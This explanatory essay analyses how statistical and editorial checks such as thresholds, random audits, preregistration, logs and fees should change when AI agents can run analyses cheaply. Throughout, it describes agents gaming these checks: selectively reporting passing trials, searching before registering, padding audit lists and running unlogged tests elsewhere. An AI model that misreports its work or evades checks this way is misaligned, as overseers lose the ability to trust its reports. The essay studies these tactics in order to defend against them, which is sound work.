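According to dyb, the paper proves that lowering the p-value threshold is strictly worse than requiring more disclosed passes. Suppose, for example, that no single result, however extreme, is more than 16 times as likely for a useful change as for a useless one, perhaps because some extreme results are mistakes. The team lead asks for one result so strong that a useless change produces it once in 1,000 trials and a useful change 16 times in 1,000. An agent that runs 100 trials per change then gets 9.5% of useless changes and 80% of useful ones accepted.

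Now trials become ten times cheaper and the agent runs 1,000 of them, ten times as many as before. If she makes her threshold ten times stricter in response, she accepts almost exactly the same shares as before. However strict her threshold is, one result can never raise her posterior above 0.8.

She does better by counting how many trials pass at the ordinary 5% level. If she requires ten passes when the agent can run 100 trials, 2.8% of useless changes meet the standard and nearly all useful ones do. If she requires 100 passes when the agent can run 1,000, a useless change meets the standard about once in ten billion attempts, provided the trials are independent. Under this rule, being able to run many trials gives her far better evidence than she had before.

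An agent has no reason to plan to spend more than U on a claim, so it will plan at most U/c trials. Useless changes pass 5% of trials and useful ones pass 80%, so the required number of passes must stay between 5% and 80% of U/c, and therefore grow in proportion to 1/c. This rule resembles Felgenhauer and Schulte's rising standard of evidence, but Fishman and Sekeres also show that no other acceptance rule could improve on it by more than a constant factor.

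### How much a report can tell an editor

Their proof uses a limit on information that applies to every acceptance rule, however clever. Let A again be the chance of accepting a true claim and B the chance of accepting a false one. The standard inequality of this kind is

A ln(A/B) + (1 − A) ln[(1 − A)/(1 − B)] ≤ information in the report

The left-hand side measures how differently the journal treats true and false claims. The right-hand side is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the report if the claim is true divided by its chance if the claim is false. The average is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and the averages for independent results add up.

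In the running example, one honestly reported trial provides 0.8 × ln 16 + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9 nats of evidence. A team lead who wants to accept 99% of useful changes and only 0.1% of useless ones needs 6.8 nats, so she needs at least four trials, whatever rule she applies to them.

The agent runs the same 100 trials whatever the lead requires, but she learns only from what it has to show her. The full results would give her 191 nats. If the agent only has to show one pass, meeting that requirement gives her 0.006 nats, because 99.4% of useless changes can meet it too. Requiring ten passes raises this to 3.6 nats, and requiring 40 raises it to 58.

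According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres prove that when the number of disclosed results grows more slowly than the search, a researcher who searched diligently and submitted a few results looks the same as one who p-hacked. This loss of discrimination is relative to the amount of evidence the search produced, and a short report can still be good enough for a decision. With normal noise, 100 measured gains carry 309 nats of evidence. The team lead's earlier rule accepted a change if its best gain exceeded 3.75 standard errors. That rule uses only about 4.7 of those nats, yet both its error rates are below 1%.

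So a stricter threshold helps more than dyb's summary suggests, as long as the noise is normally distributed. The stronger argument for a longer list of checks is that it is less vulnerable to isolated errors. One faulty run can produce a gain large enough to pass a strict threshold, but it cannot produce ten separate passes. Neither remedy protects against an error in the shared data, which could produce all ten.

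### From 50 checks to 7,000

Fishman and Sekeres estimated how far the requirement would have to rise in economics. An automated reproduction of a paper took 14 minutes, about 1/172 of the 40 hours taken by the fastest human reanalysis in a replication study of 41 papers. They then had AI agents run 5,793 specifications for about 100 papers from American Economic Association journals. The correlation between one specification's result and the next was 0.151, so they counted each specification as roughly 0.85 of an independent test.

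The researchers took 50 regressions, the number reported in the median paper, as the old standard. They found that a journal would now have to require about 6,994 passing checks to hold the share of false claims among accepted papers at 5%. Each check now costs 1/172 of what it did, so the whole list would cost about as much as 41 checks did before.

They use the number to illustrate why counting checks no longer works. Nobody would read 7,000 regressions, and the average paper in their sample had only about 60 reasonable specifications to run. They would rather have journals audit a specification surface, a list of all the reasonable analyses that the researcher commits to before seeing any results.

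The number also depends heavily on a single timing comparison. If the requirement rises in proportion to the cost ratio, other timing comparisons produce very different numbers.

| Cost of an automated reanalysis | Cost of a human reanalysis | Ratio | Required checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 minutes | 40 hours, the fastest | 172 | 6,994 |
| Fishman and Sekeres's conservative ratio | | 103 | about 4,200 |
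| 14 minutes | 13 eight-hour days, the average | 446 | about 18,000 |
| 14 minutes and an hour of human checking | 40 hours | 32 | about 1,300 |
| 14 minutes and a day of human checking | 40 hours | 5 | about 200 |

The last three rows are calculations from the same figures, not results from the paper. The fourth and fifth allow for the human time needed to find silent errors in agents' scripts. But a dishonest researcher could skip the search for errors and would then face the costs in the first row. Even 200 passing checks is four times the old standard, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

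dyb notes that the fastest human time makes the ratio conservative. But the comparison covers an entire reproduction, while c in the model is the cost of one more test. A person who has already written the code for a regression can add a control variable in a few minutes. The cost of the fiftieth specification may therefore have fallen much less than 172-fold.

The estimated correlation needs similar caution. Fishman and Sekeres use an AR(1) process, in which each result depends directly only on the one before, so a correlation of 0.151 between neighbouring results falls to about 0.02 between results two steps apart. But correlation from a shared dataset doesn't fade with distance along a list.

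They sorted claims into three groups by the strength of the evidence and estimated that 62% belonged to the null group. The test statistics in that group centre on 1.6, so a claim from it would pass a two-sided 5% test about 36% of the time. A journal might demand 40 passes from a fixed list of 60 tests. A claim from the null group would meet that demand less than once in 100,000 attempts if the tests were independent, but about 4% of the time if every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.15.

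Other fields may need a different correction. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) used AI agents to reproduce medical findings and try alternative analyses. The alternatives had major effects on 55 of the 579 fully reproduced findings (9.5%), which suggests that these findings are less sensitive to the choice of analysis than results from the social science datasets that Bertran and colleagues and others examined.

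### When some manipulation is worth tolerating

Stricter thresholds and longer lists of checks are both meant to keep false claims from being published. Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025), in *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, argue that a journal should publish some manipulated results. In their model, the journal tries to direct readers' limited attention to findings that would change their decisions. A researcher sees a study's true result and can then report a biased one, with a penalty that grows with the bias. Readers take whatever the journal publishes at face value.

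If a journal publishes every result above a cutoff, researchers whose results fall just below it will manipulate them to exceed it. The journal can prevent this by publishing results slightly below the cutoff at random, with a probability that rises towards one as they approach it, at a rate that leaves researchers nothing to gain from manipulation. But then it publishes too many unimportant results, so the best rule keeps the random publication and raises the cutoff. Some results that deserve attention fall below the new cutoff, and researchers inflate them a little to improve their chances. Jagadeesan and Viviano show that the harm from these small biases is less than the benefit of getting the results published.

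They then let the journal require clean experiments with a pre-analysis plan, which fixes the analysis before the researcher sees the data. The researcher pays for the experiment, so the journal has to publish often enough to make running one worthwhile. Suppose an experiment costs $300, publication is worth $1,000 to the researcher, and 10% of results would deserve attention. The journal would have to publish 30% of the experiments for researchers to run them, three times the share that deserve attention. If clean research is expensive enough, the journal does better with studies that researchers can manipulate, even when both kinds are equally precise.

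This argument is weaker when cheap trials also make clean research cheap. If the experiment in the example cost less than $100, researchers would still run it even if the journal published only the important 10%. Jagadeesan and Viviano prove that the journal should then prefer the clean experiment. Clean research is cheap in much computational work, because an analysis fixed in advance uses no more computing than one chosen afterwards.

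Cheap trials also make manipulation cheaper. Jagadeesan and Viviano's guarantee that the manipulable study is better holds only when the journal's loss from having to reward expensive clean research exceeds 1/d², where d is the cost of one unit of bias relative to the value of publication. If d falls to a tenth of its value, that bound becomes a hundred times higher.

However, a tenfold fall in the cost per trial need not reduce d that much. If a researcher can select only on independent normal noise, choosing the best of 10,000 trials gives an average bias of 3.9 standard errors. After the fall in cost, the same budget covers 100,000 trials, and the average bias rises to 4.4. On that rough measure, d falls by about an eighth and the hurdle rises by 30%. The argument for tolerating manipulation could still hold after a change of that size. It is more likely to fail when analyses measure different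 things, because noise then no longer limits the bias.

The hardest cases are those where agents make the analysis much easier but not the clean experiment. One of Jagadeesan and Viviano's examples is a drug trial that replaces the placebo group with a synthetic control group assembled from old medical records. Recruiting placebo patients remains expensive, but an agent could try thousands of synthetic control groups in an afternoon and pick the one that makes the drug look best. The journal would still save the cost of encouraging a full trial, but it could no longer count on the bias being small.

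## Commitments, logs and random audits

A stricter threshold or a longer list of checks still lets the sender choose which results the receiver sees. The receiver could instead choose some of the results herself, make the sender commit to an analysis before it sees the data, or ask for a record of everything it ran.

### Letting the receiver pick

Sekeres analyses a random audit in which the team lead and the agent start with a finite list of reasonable analyses, fixed before anyone sees results. After the agent submits its claim, the team lead draws r analyses from the list at random, and the agent or a referee runs them. She must not reveal the draw before the submission or change it afterwards, so that the agent can't prepare for it or negotiate it away.

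In the running example, one favourable audited result multiplies her odds by 16, as an honest trial would, and takes her from a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 0.8. Two raise the posterior to about 0.985. Unfavourable results count too, so her best rule is to require a minimum number of favourable results among the analyses she audits.

| Analyses drawn | Passes needed | Useful changes adopted | Useless changes adopted | Value per 100 proposals |
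| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 80% | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.25% | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 90% | 0.7% | 15.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 94% | 0.12% | 18.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.006% | 19.9 |

The last column adds 1 for each useful change and subtracts 4 for each useless one, so perfect decisions would score 20. A single draw doesn't improve her expected score, because a pass raises her probability that the change is useful only to 0.8, where she is indifferent between adopting it and rejecting it.

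None of these figures depends on how many analyses the agent could run, because the agent had no influence over the draw. When the agent selects which results to report, the number of passes she requires has to grow with the number of analyses it could run.

If the list is short, she can't treat the audit as independent of the results the agent has already shown her. For example, if the agent has presented three passes from a list of ten analyses, her probability that the change works is 0.96. Even a useless change for which the agent could present three passes has at least three among the ten, so a pass on a randomly chosen analysis multiplies her odds by only 2.6.

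Correlation between analyses also weakens an audit. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the rule of three passes in five draws accepts 2% of useless changes and 85% of useful ones, compared with 0.12% and 94% if the analyses were independent. With normally distributed noise, auditing any number of these correlated analyses gives no more information than two independent trials would, because half of the noise is common to all of them.

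### Building and freezing the list

The audit is only as good as its list of analyses, called the specification surface. Sekeres sets three requirements for this list. It must be defined before the results are known, or by a procedure that others can audit. It must include the choices that a sceptical but reasonable reader would want varied, and every analysis on it must address the same claim.

Fishman and Sekeres built such lists with AI agents. As dyb describes the procedure, one agent writes the list and a second checks and edits it before any analysis runs. The software then runs only the listed analyses and records a hash of the output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Afterwards, another agent looks for departures from the list without rerunning anything. The procedure failed on two of 41 papers, one because it used a structural macroeconomic model and the other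 because its data were restricted.

A preregistration usually commits a researcher to one hypothesis and a plan for testing it, while a specification surface commits them to reporting every reasonable test of it. dyb argues that preregistration only moves the selection elsewhere, since researchers can register many plans and publish the successful ones. They could do the same with surfaces, so a registry has to show abandoned entries in either case.

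Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, applied a similar procedure to 324 finance and accounting papers. For each paper, one agent listed the choices that could affect the main estimate, typically 26 choices with 215 options in total. A second agent rejected about a fifth of the options as invalid, such as controlling for a variable that the treatment itself affects. It then combined the remaining options for the four to eight choices it considered most important, which produced a median of 192 specifications per paper. The second agent also fixed the method of statistical inference before any agent estimated an alternative specification.

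On average, only 25% of the specifications kept the published sign with a p-value below 0.10. The share was 41% for claims whose main estimate the agents had reproduced. These figures don't show that most of the claims are false, because the agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and usually had to rebuild the dataset. Gao and Xiao also point out that even a real effect may stop being significant when an alternative analysis is noisier or measures something slightly different.

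The 80% pass rate for useful changes in the running example may therefore be too high for a varied list of analyses. If a true claim passed only 40% of the analyses and a false one still passed 5%, one audited pass would raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to 0.67, and the team lead would need a second audited pass.

The person or agent that writes the list can also influence the verdict. The median list varied only six of the 26 choices. In 50 of the 306 papers that claimed an effect in a particular direction, changing a single choice moved the share of specifications supporting the claim from at least half to at most a tenth. If the list had held that choice fixed, readers would have seen a much stronger or much weaker result.

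### Preregistration when the subjects are AI agents

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration form for experiments that use AI agents as participants. It covers choices that a form for human studies would not.

| Part of the experiment | What the researcher fixes in advance |
| --- | --- |
| Model | The exact version, with the access date for a hosted model or the checkpoint for a downloaded one |
| Settings | Sampling settings and random seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
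| Prompts | The full text, word for word, including system instructions and examples |
| Outcome | The main measure, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |
| Scoring | The grading model and its prompt, if a model scores the answers |
| Exclusions | What to do with refusals and malformed answers |
| Robustness checks | Every model, prompt and setting to be compared, with a commitment to report them all |

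Researchers can still adapt the design if they write down the rule beforehand. For example, the rule might be to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%. They must also disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development and confirm that data collection has not begun.

The economist John Horton and his co-authors doubt that preregistration helps much when an experiment costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can search more, and notes that meta-analysts widely register their plans even though anyone can reanalyse the existing literature almost for free. The reply is sound, but a registration only constrains a researcher if someone compares it with the finished paper. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, cites an analysis of 201 articles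 in PLOS journals, of which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. An AI reviewer could compare every submission with its preregistration.

### What a log can prove

A complete log would show the receiver how many trials were run, which she needs to know to correct for selection. AI-assisted analysis often leaves no such record. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) describes this problem as "invisible forking", in which the assistant does not retain earlier specifications from one prompt to the next and keeps no audit trail unless the analyst sets one up.

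Logs help to expose selective reporting. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested whether an AI classifier could detect when AI scientist systems, which carry out research projects from start to finish, had tried several methods and reported only the best. Given only a system's paper, the classifier caught 32% of the cases and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. With the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. A flag based on the logs and code multiplies the odds of selective reporting by about 2.5, compared with 1.3 for the paper alone, so it is little more than a reason to look more closely.

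Some researchers have built the commitment into their software. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment works only if the protocol is identical to the committed version. Each run leaves a receipt with its token count, cost and verdict. One of the 15 planned runs failed repeatedly. The log shows five attempts and a rule, written before the fifth, that another failure would count as missing data. The final table does not show the retries.

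It also matters who holds the record. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) published its plan, amendments and results as successive entries in a public repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) relies on file timestamps and hashes in the project's own repository, and says that these are not a third-party registry. A hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not when that was or whether the researcher had hashed other plans and deleted them. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) also used a hashed plan without a public deposit. It states that nobody analysed the results of its discarded runs, which may well be true but can't be confirmed from the hash.

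*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for brain-imaging research that uses logs to set the statistical correction. The system locks a hashed plan before it reads any outcome data. It then counts the tests in three ways (those the agent declared, those in its history and those the software fitted) and corrects for the largest count. An agent therefore can't weaken the correction by declaring too few tests.

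But the agent can still run tests that none of the three counts will include. If the log shows 20 independent tests, dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20 gives 0.25% per test and keeps the chance of any false positive just below 5%. If the agent also ran 980 tests on another machine, the chance with the same threshold is 92%.

A compute record from the provider is harder to fake because the provider has its own reasons to keep it accurate. It can set an upper limit on the number of trials even if it doesn't describe them. If each training run takes 50 chip-hours and the account used 1,000, the agent ran at most 20 on that account. Even a loose limit is useful for correcting measured gains. A team lead who corrects for 100 independent trials when the agent ran 20 subtracts 2.51 standard errors instead of 1.87. The record helps little with analyses that run in seconds on a laptop, or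 when the sender has a second account. Forcing senders to disclose everything can also discourage useful research, as in Henry's model.

### Running the work again

Receivers can now rerun much of this work themselves. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), Hullman describes asking a coding agent to reproduce one of her own papers and vary the analysis, which was far quicker than doing it herself or asking a student. Quick reruns let receivers catch misstated numbers, try options the sender left out and audit the work without the sender's help. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) models journals with limited reviewer time and likewise finds that better verification technology lets the same reviewers establish more. But rerunning an analysis on the same data doesn't remove the noise in that data, so a result the agent selected because of that noise will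 pass again.

### Searching before the commitment

All these remedies depend on the search starting after the commitment. An agent can search first, choose a plan that works and then register it. The registration date is genuine, and the agent follows the plan exactly.

Suppose the agent privately runs 100 independent analyses of existing data and registers the one with the best result. How much evidence a pass provides then depends on which data the registered test uses.

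| When the agent chose its plan | Data used for the registered test | Useless changes that pass | Posterior after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before seeing any data | Existing data | 5% | 0.80 |
| After 100 private analyses | Same data | 99% | 0.20 |
| After 100 private analyses | Same data pooled with an equal amount of new data | 56% | 0.31 |
| After 100 private analyses | New data only | 5% | 0.80 |

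The search does no harm when the plan is tested on fresh data, because the luck that made the plan look good doesn't carry over. The third row shows why pilot data have to stay out of the final sample. Half of the data in that row are new, but the selected half still pushes most of the useless changes over the threshold.

A random audit has the same weakness. If 1,000 independent analyses are defensible, a useless change passes about 50 of them. The agent can propose a list of 20 that includes 18 of those passes and two failures to look credible. If the team lead draws three analyses at random and requires two passes, the useless change passes the audit 98% of the time, compared with 0.7% for an honest list. If she runs the same list on new data, the rate falls to 0.7%. A log that begins at registration omits the 1,000 earlier analyses.

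An agent can still report selectively when it tests on fresh data. If it can register 20 plans, test each on its own new sample and show only the one that passed, a useless change will appear to work 64% of the time. The receiver therefore needs to see every registration, including those for plans that failed or were abandoned.

#### Searching over hypotheses

The agent can also search for a better claim instead of a better test. Sekeres shows that even an audit of the full list can't stop this, because with enough useless changes, one will meet any fixed standard by luck. If each useless change has a 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 46% with 20 changes and 95% with 100.

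That calculation assumes that every candidate is useless. If one in five is useful and the agent tests each of them honestly once, 80% of those that pass are useful, and the team lead loses nothing by seeing only the passes. But an agent that can generate thousands of ideas may bring her much weaker ones. If only one in 100 is useful, a candidate that passes once has a 14% chance of being useful. A second pass on new data raises that to 72%, still below the 80% she would infer from the new result alone and her usual prior of one in five. New data therefore removes the selection bias from the evidence, but she also has to ask how many ideas the agent considered and how good they usually are.

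#### Where fresh data comes from

For a small trained model, an agent can easily get fresh data by using new seeds and new test questions. At frontier scale, the large run can provide the fresh data if the agent registers its prediction before the run starts.

When the dataset is fixed, a trusted party can withhold part of it. In *CONFIRM*, an agent whose claim fails may propose revised analyses, but it can't change the question, the expected direction or the pass criteria. The system counts every revision and tests a surviving plan on holdout data that the search didn't use. Wei and colleagues tried the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws, such as groups scanned at different sites. It wrongly supported at most 3%, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives. It also supported up to 61% of the claims that the literature backs. The error rate is low partly because each flaw violates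 a requirement that the system checks. The test still shows that AI judges often miss these flaws, even when given the evidence.

A holdout also reduces statistical power. If the agent in the running example searches half of the data and tests on the other half, the chance that a useful change passes falls from 80% to 55%. A pass then raises the posterior to only 0.73, so the team lead would need a stricter test or more data.

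Fresh data is hardest to guarantee when the records are old and public. Nobody can prove they have never looked at a well-known survey. An AI agent may also have learned published results from its training data, as Bertran and colleagues saw when agents reported findings from memory. Readers of a preregistration written today for such a dataset mostly have to trust that whoever wrote it did not already know the results.

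### Hullman's objection

Hullman objects to AI review systems that use robustness, replication and preregistration as filters for scientific quality. She accepts automated integrity checks, such as whether the code reproduces the stated results and whether the citations exist. She thinks going further treats rules of thumb as proven tests of good science.

The share of reasonable analyses that support a claim is not the probability that the claim is true, because those analyses are not a random sample from any population. False results can also replicate, for example when a test set leaks into the training data. Error rates can be valid without preregistration if the calculation accounts for choices that depended on the data. Requiring preregistration may also favour questions that are easy to specify in advance over exploration and new theory. Once reviewers reward agreement across analyses,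 replication and preregistration, researchers will work to produce these signals.

Hullman saw the first mistake in her own experiment with the coding agent. The agent summarised the varied analyses of her paper by counting how many were significant, which her blog post warns against.

A random audit can answer this part of the objection. The receiver draws the analyses at random herself, so she doesn't have to assume that nature did. She compares how likely the result is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false, and then applies her prior, rather than treating the pass rate as the probability that the claim is true. This is close to what Hullman asks of anyone who proposes a review tool, which is to state what the signal is supposed to reveal, which decision it will inform and why the two are connected. Hullman's stronger standard is whether the signal improves decisions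 under an explicit model. In the running example, the team lead would reject every proposal on her prior alone, and an audit of three analyses is worth 15.6 useful changes per 100 proposals.

The reply works only if she has good estimates of the two chances. The example assumes they are 80% and 5%, but nobody knows them for a typical list in finance or psychology. Gao and Xiao measured how often published claims hold across alternative analyses, but nobody knows which of those claims are true, so their results don't give either chance. Researchers could estimate the chance for false claims by running the whole list on data with shuffled treatment labels. To estimate the chance for true claims, they would need effects of known size, either planted in the data or established by much larger studies.

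The value of a signal also depends on the question. Hullman applied her own standard to a model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether a result was significant, or whether an exact replication had succeeded, didn't improve decisions about whether the effect had the reported sign, but it did help to judge whether the effect was large compared with the noise. An audit likewise addresses selection among analyses, but it doesn't show whether the benchmark measures anything the team lead cares about. If all the analyses share a flaw, a randomly chosen one will have it too.

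Gao and Xiao warn that if referees expect every result to pass every check, authors may report only the checks that pass. In their sample, authors said nothing about 42% of the choices that the agents rated most threatening to the claim. A random audit reduces this incentive because leaving a check out of the paper doesn't remove it from the list. Researchers still have an incentive to influence the list itself and to study only questions whose results will pass easily.

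## Charging for claims and the cost of checking them

When trials were expensive, their cost discouraged senders from testing claims they thought were false. A receiver can try to restore that deterrent by charging for claims. This works well if the sender has to pay before seeing the data, but hardly at all if the sender can see the data first.

### The cost of a test against the stakes

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, studies a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that does not. The regulator commits to a statistical test, and the company decides whether to pay for the trial. A company with a useless product stays out if

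false-positive rate × U < cost of the test

The regulator can therefore tolerate a false-positive rate no higher than the cost of the test divided by the stakes. This is the same ratio that deterred an agent from rerunning a test of its own design, except that here it deters the company from running even the first test.

Suppose an agent knows its change is useless, acceptance is worth $1,000 to it, and the false-positive rate is 0.05. A test is worth $50 to this agent, so the charge has to exceed $50 to deter it. If the team lead charges $60 per claim and tests each claim on new data, the agent would lose $10 on average, so it doesn't submit the claim. An agent with a useful change expects to gain $800 from the test, so it pays, and pays again if the claim fails the test.

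Repeated attempts don't help the agent with the useless change, because it would need 20 on average, which would cost $1,200. *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) makes the same point about drug trials. If running one trial loses money on average, so does running many and picking the best.

As with random acceptance, the team lead has to commit to her rule. If the charge keeps every useless change away, the changes she receives are all useful, and she will be tempted to adopt even those that fail. An agent with a useless change would then pay $60 to get a certain $1,000.

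For an average drug, Tetenov puts the cost of the final phase of trials at $119.2 million and the benefit of approval at $802 million, which gives a tolerable false-positive rate of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the rate is 2.7%. A single test at the 5% level would therefore deter a company from running trials of a useless drug with average sales prospects, but not of one expected to sell in the top tenth. These figures are rough because the $802 million is average research spending per approved drug, used as a stand-in for profit.

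An earlier version, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), shows that this rule gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome when it has no idea how many bad proposals exist. A regulator with a prior would set a looser standard, accepting a few slightly harmful proposals to approve more good ones. The two standards converge as the share of bad proposals approaches one. That limit reasonably describes a world in which agents can generate weak ideas almost without end.

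A large enough payment can nearly replace the test. Suppose the team lead adopts 90% of paid claims without checking them and tests the other 10%. She then accepts 90.5% of useless changes and 98% of useful ones, so a charge between $905 and $980 still deters senders of useless changes but not senders of useful ones. With the test alone, any charge between $50 and $800 would work. The weaker the test, the larger the share of their gain honest senders have to pay.

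### Agents that are not sure

An agent usually doesn't know whether its change helps. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show what the receiver can infer from the fact that such a sender paid. Call the charge C and the false-positive rate f. The sender pays only if its chance of acceptance is at least C/U. The chance that its claim is both false and accepted is at most f. Dividing the second by the first gives

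false share of accepted claims ≤ fU/C

The receiver doesn't need a prior of her own, because she can infer enough about the sender's beliefs from how much it is willing to pay.

| Charge | Lowest probability of helping at which the agent pays | Probability of helping after a pass, for that agent | Probability guaranteed by the bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 | 1.3% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| $100 | 6.7% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
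| $200 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| $250 | 27% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A charge just above $50 therefore deters only an agent that is almost certain its change is useless. The team lead has to charge $250 to guarantee a posterior of 0.8. An agent with the usual prior of 0.2 would not pay that much without first learning more about its change.

Bates and colleagues also prove a version in which senders can believe anything, as long as they don't lose money as a group. Overconfident senders may break that condition. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 25% of papers were accepted. If acceptance were worth $1,000, the median author would pay up to $700 to submit, although a submission would be worth about $250 on average.

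For drugs, Bates and colleagues recommend a false-positive rate of about a quarter of the ratio of cost to reward, which keeps the false share of approvals below 25%. They assume that trials cost $50 million and that approval requires two successful trials, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate. Their formula then gives an upper bound on the false share of approvals of about 1% for drugs worth $1 billion and 12.5% for drugs worth $10 billion. For drugs worth $100 billion, the bound exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. They conclude that current rules are too strict for typical drugs and too loose for the most profitable ones.

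The bound limits how often accepted claims are false, but not how much harm the false ones do. Tetenov describes a proposal with a 10% chance of being very good and a 90% chance of being harmful. The proponent gains from a success and doesn't share the harm, so it pays for the test even though the regulator loses on average.

The reward can also vary with the strength of the evidence. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes earlier work from the same group as Bates's that treats the arrangement as a contract. Any such contract deters a useless claim if the claim's average reward is below the charge. For example, the team lead could run two tests on new data and offer a limited rollout worth $400 for one pass and full adoption worth $1,000 for two. The average reward would be $40.50 for a useless change and $768 for a useful one, so a $60 charge would still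 deter useless claims but not useful ones. A useful change that passed only one test would still get a limited rollout.

### Paying before seeing the data

In Tetenov's model, the company pays for the whole trial before any data exist. A charge at submission does not have the same effect if the agent already has the data. The next table shows the results of a $60 charge when the team lead adopts every change that passes. As before, 20 of 100 changes are useful.

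| What the agent knows when it pays | Useful changes adopted | Useless changes adopted | Share of adopted changes that are useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the change helps, but not the test data | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| The result of one fixed test | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| The best of 20 independent analyses of the test data | 20 | 51 | 28% |
| The best of 100 independent analyses of the test data | 20 | 80 | 20% |

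In the last three rows, the agent pays $60 only when it already has a passing result, so it is guaranteed $1,000 in return. Only a charge above $1,000 would deter it, but that would also keep out useful changes, because the charge is the same for true and false claims.

Private searching can even help the team lead if the paid test uses data the agent has not seen. It did so when small training runs were free and only the large one was expensive. By adding a charge, she can create the same incentive when the test costs pennies to run.

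The charge also has to apply to each claim. If $60 covers a submission of 20 useless claims, each with a 5% chance of passing and worth $1,000 if it does, the agent expects to win $1,000. The team lead can either charge for each claim separately or tighten the threshold for each to 0.25%, which reduces the expected winnings to $50. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that the receiver needs to correct for the number of hypotheses when research costs do not rise with that number, but not when they rise in proportion to it.

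### Penalties for claims that later fail

Sometimes new data become available only after the decision. The team lead can then adopt a change on the agent's report, retest it later and fine the agent if it fails. Assume the retest has the usual error rates, so a useless change fails 95% of the time and a useful one 20%. A fine between $1,053 and $5,000 makes a useless change unprofitable to submit but keeps a useful one worthwhile. Because the retest uses new data, the agent's earlier search doesn't make a useless change more likely to pass.

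The fine must be much larger if she can't retest everything. If she retests one adopted change in ten, the fine has to exceed $10,526, and an agent with a useful change has a 2% chance of paying it. A small team might refuse that risk even though the bet is profitable on average. An agent that owns only $500 can't lose more than that, so even a very large fine would do little to deter it.

A deposit solves the problem of collecting the money, but an honest sender must have the money up front. The deposit can be much smaller if the change is tested before it is adopted. If the team lead returns the deposit when the change passes, $53 is enough to deter an agent with a useless change, and an agent with a useful one loses only $10.60 on average per attempt.

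Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation are penalties of this kind. Bates and colleagues leave them out of their model, so they note that the true share of false approvals may be lower than their bound. Such penalties probably deter a drug company that expects to sell drugs for decades more than they deter someone with an anonymous account who can abandon it after one accepted claim.

### Small budgets and submission quotas

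A flat charge is hard to set when agents have different stakes. A useless claim has a 5% chance of passing the test, so to deter one from an agent with $10,000 at stake, the team lead has to charge more than $500. That charge would also deter an honest agent with less than $625 at stake, because its 80% chance of success is worth less than the charge. A single charge can deter useless claims without deterring honest ones only if the largest stake is less than 16 times the smallest, where 16 is the ratio of the test's power to its false-positive rate.

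Hossain and colleagues count it as an error when the regulator rejects a good product or when the company behind one doesn't take part. In their model, a company pays a fixed cost plus a cost per participant and chooses how large a trial to run. A company whose product is worse than the existing one always chooses the smallest trial allowed, because more data would make its failure more certain. If participants become nearly free, as simulated ones have, only the fixed cost deters such a company. Companies with effective but unprofitable products, such as drugs for rare diseases, may not take part.

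In their model, a looser threshold does not always raise a product's chance of passing, because the company may respond by running a smaller trial. When they applied the model to three categories of drugs, the usual 5% threshold suited drugs with about the median revenue.

Many journals have turned to quotas instead of fees. Lawford lists several adopted in 2026. Since 1 October, the preprint server arXiv has limited each submitter to two submissions a month, after monthly submissions nearly doubled in two years to 40,363. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* introduced an annual quota in July, after its submissions tripled in a year. *California Management Review* added a submission fee in September after finding its existing caps insufficient.

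A quota makes authors choose, because a slot they use for one paper is not available for another. In Lawford's model, an author has M papers, may submit K of them and knows which are best. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the submitted papers is

1 − (K + 1) / [2(M + 1)]

With two slots, this is 0.86 for an author with ten papers and 0.985 for one with a hundred. Authors only have to rank their own papers correctly, and there is some evidence that they can. At a major machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did.

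If a fee affects all authors equally, the papers under review are slightly better on average than under a quota that produces the same number of submissions, because an author with an unusually strong set of papers can submit more of them. Differences in budgets can reverse this. Suppose each author has eight papers, the journal can review two per author on average, and a fee is twice as burdensome for half of the authors. If the fee is set to keep submissions at that level, the poorer half submit nothing. The average quality of the papers under review is then 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota. With 100 papers per author, the averages are nearly the same, at 0.980 with the fee and 0.985 with the quota, but the poorer half still submit nothing.

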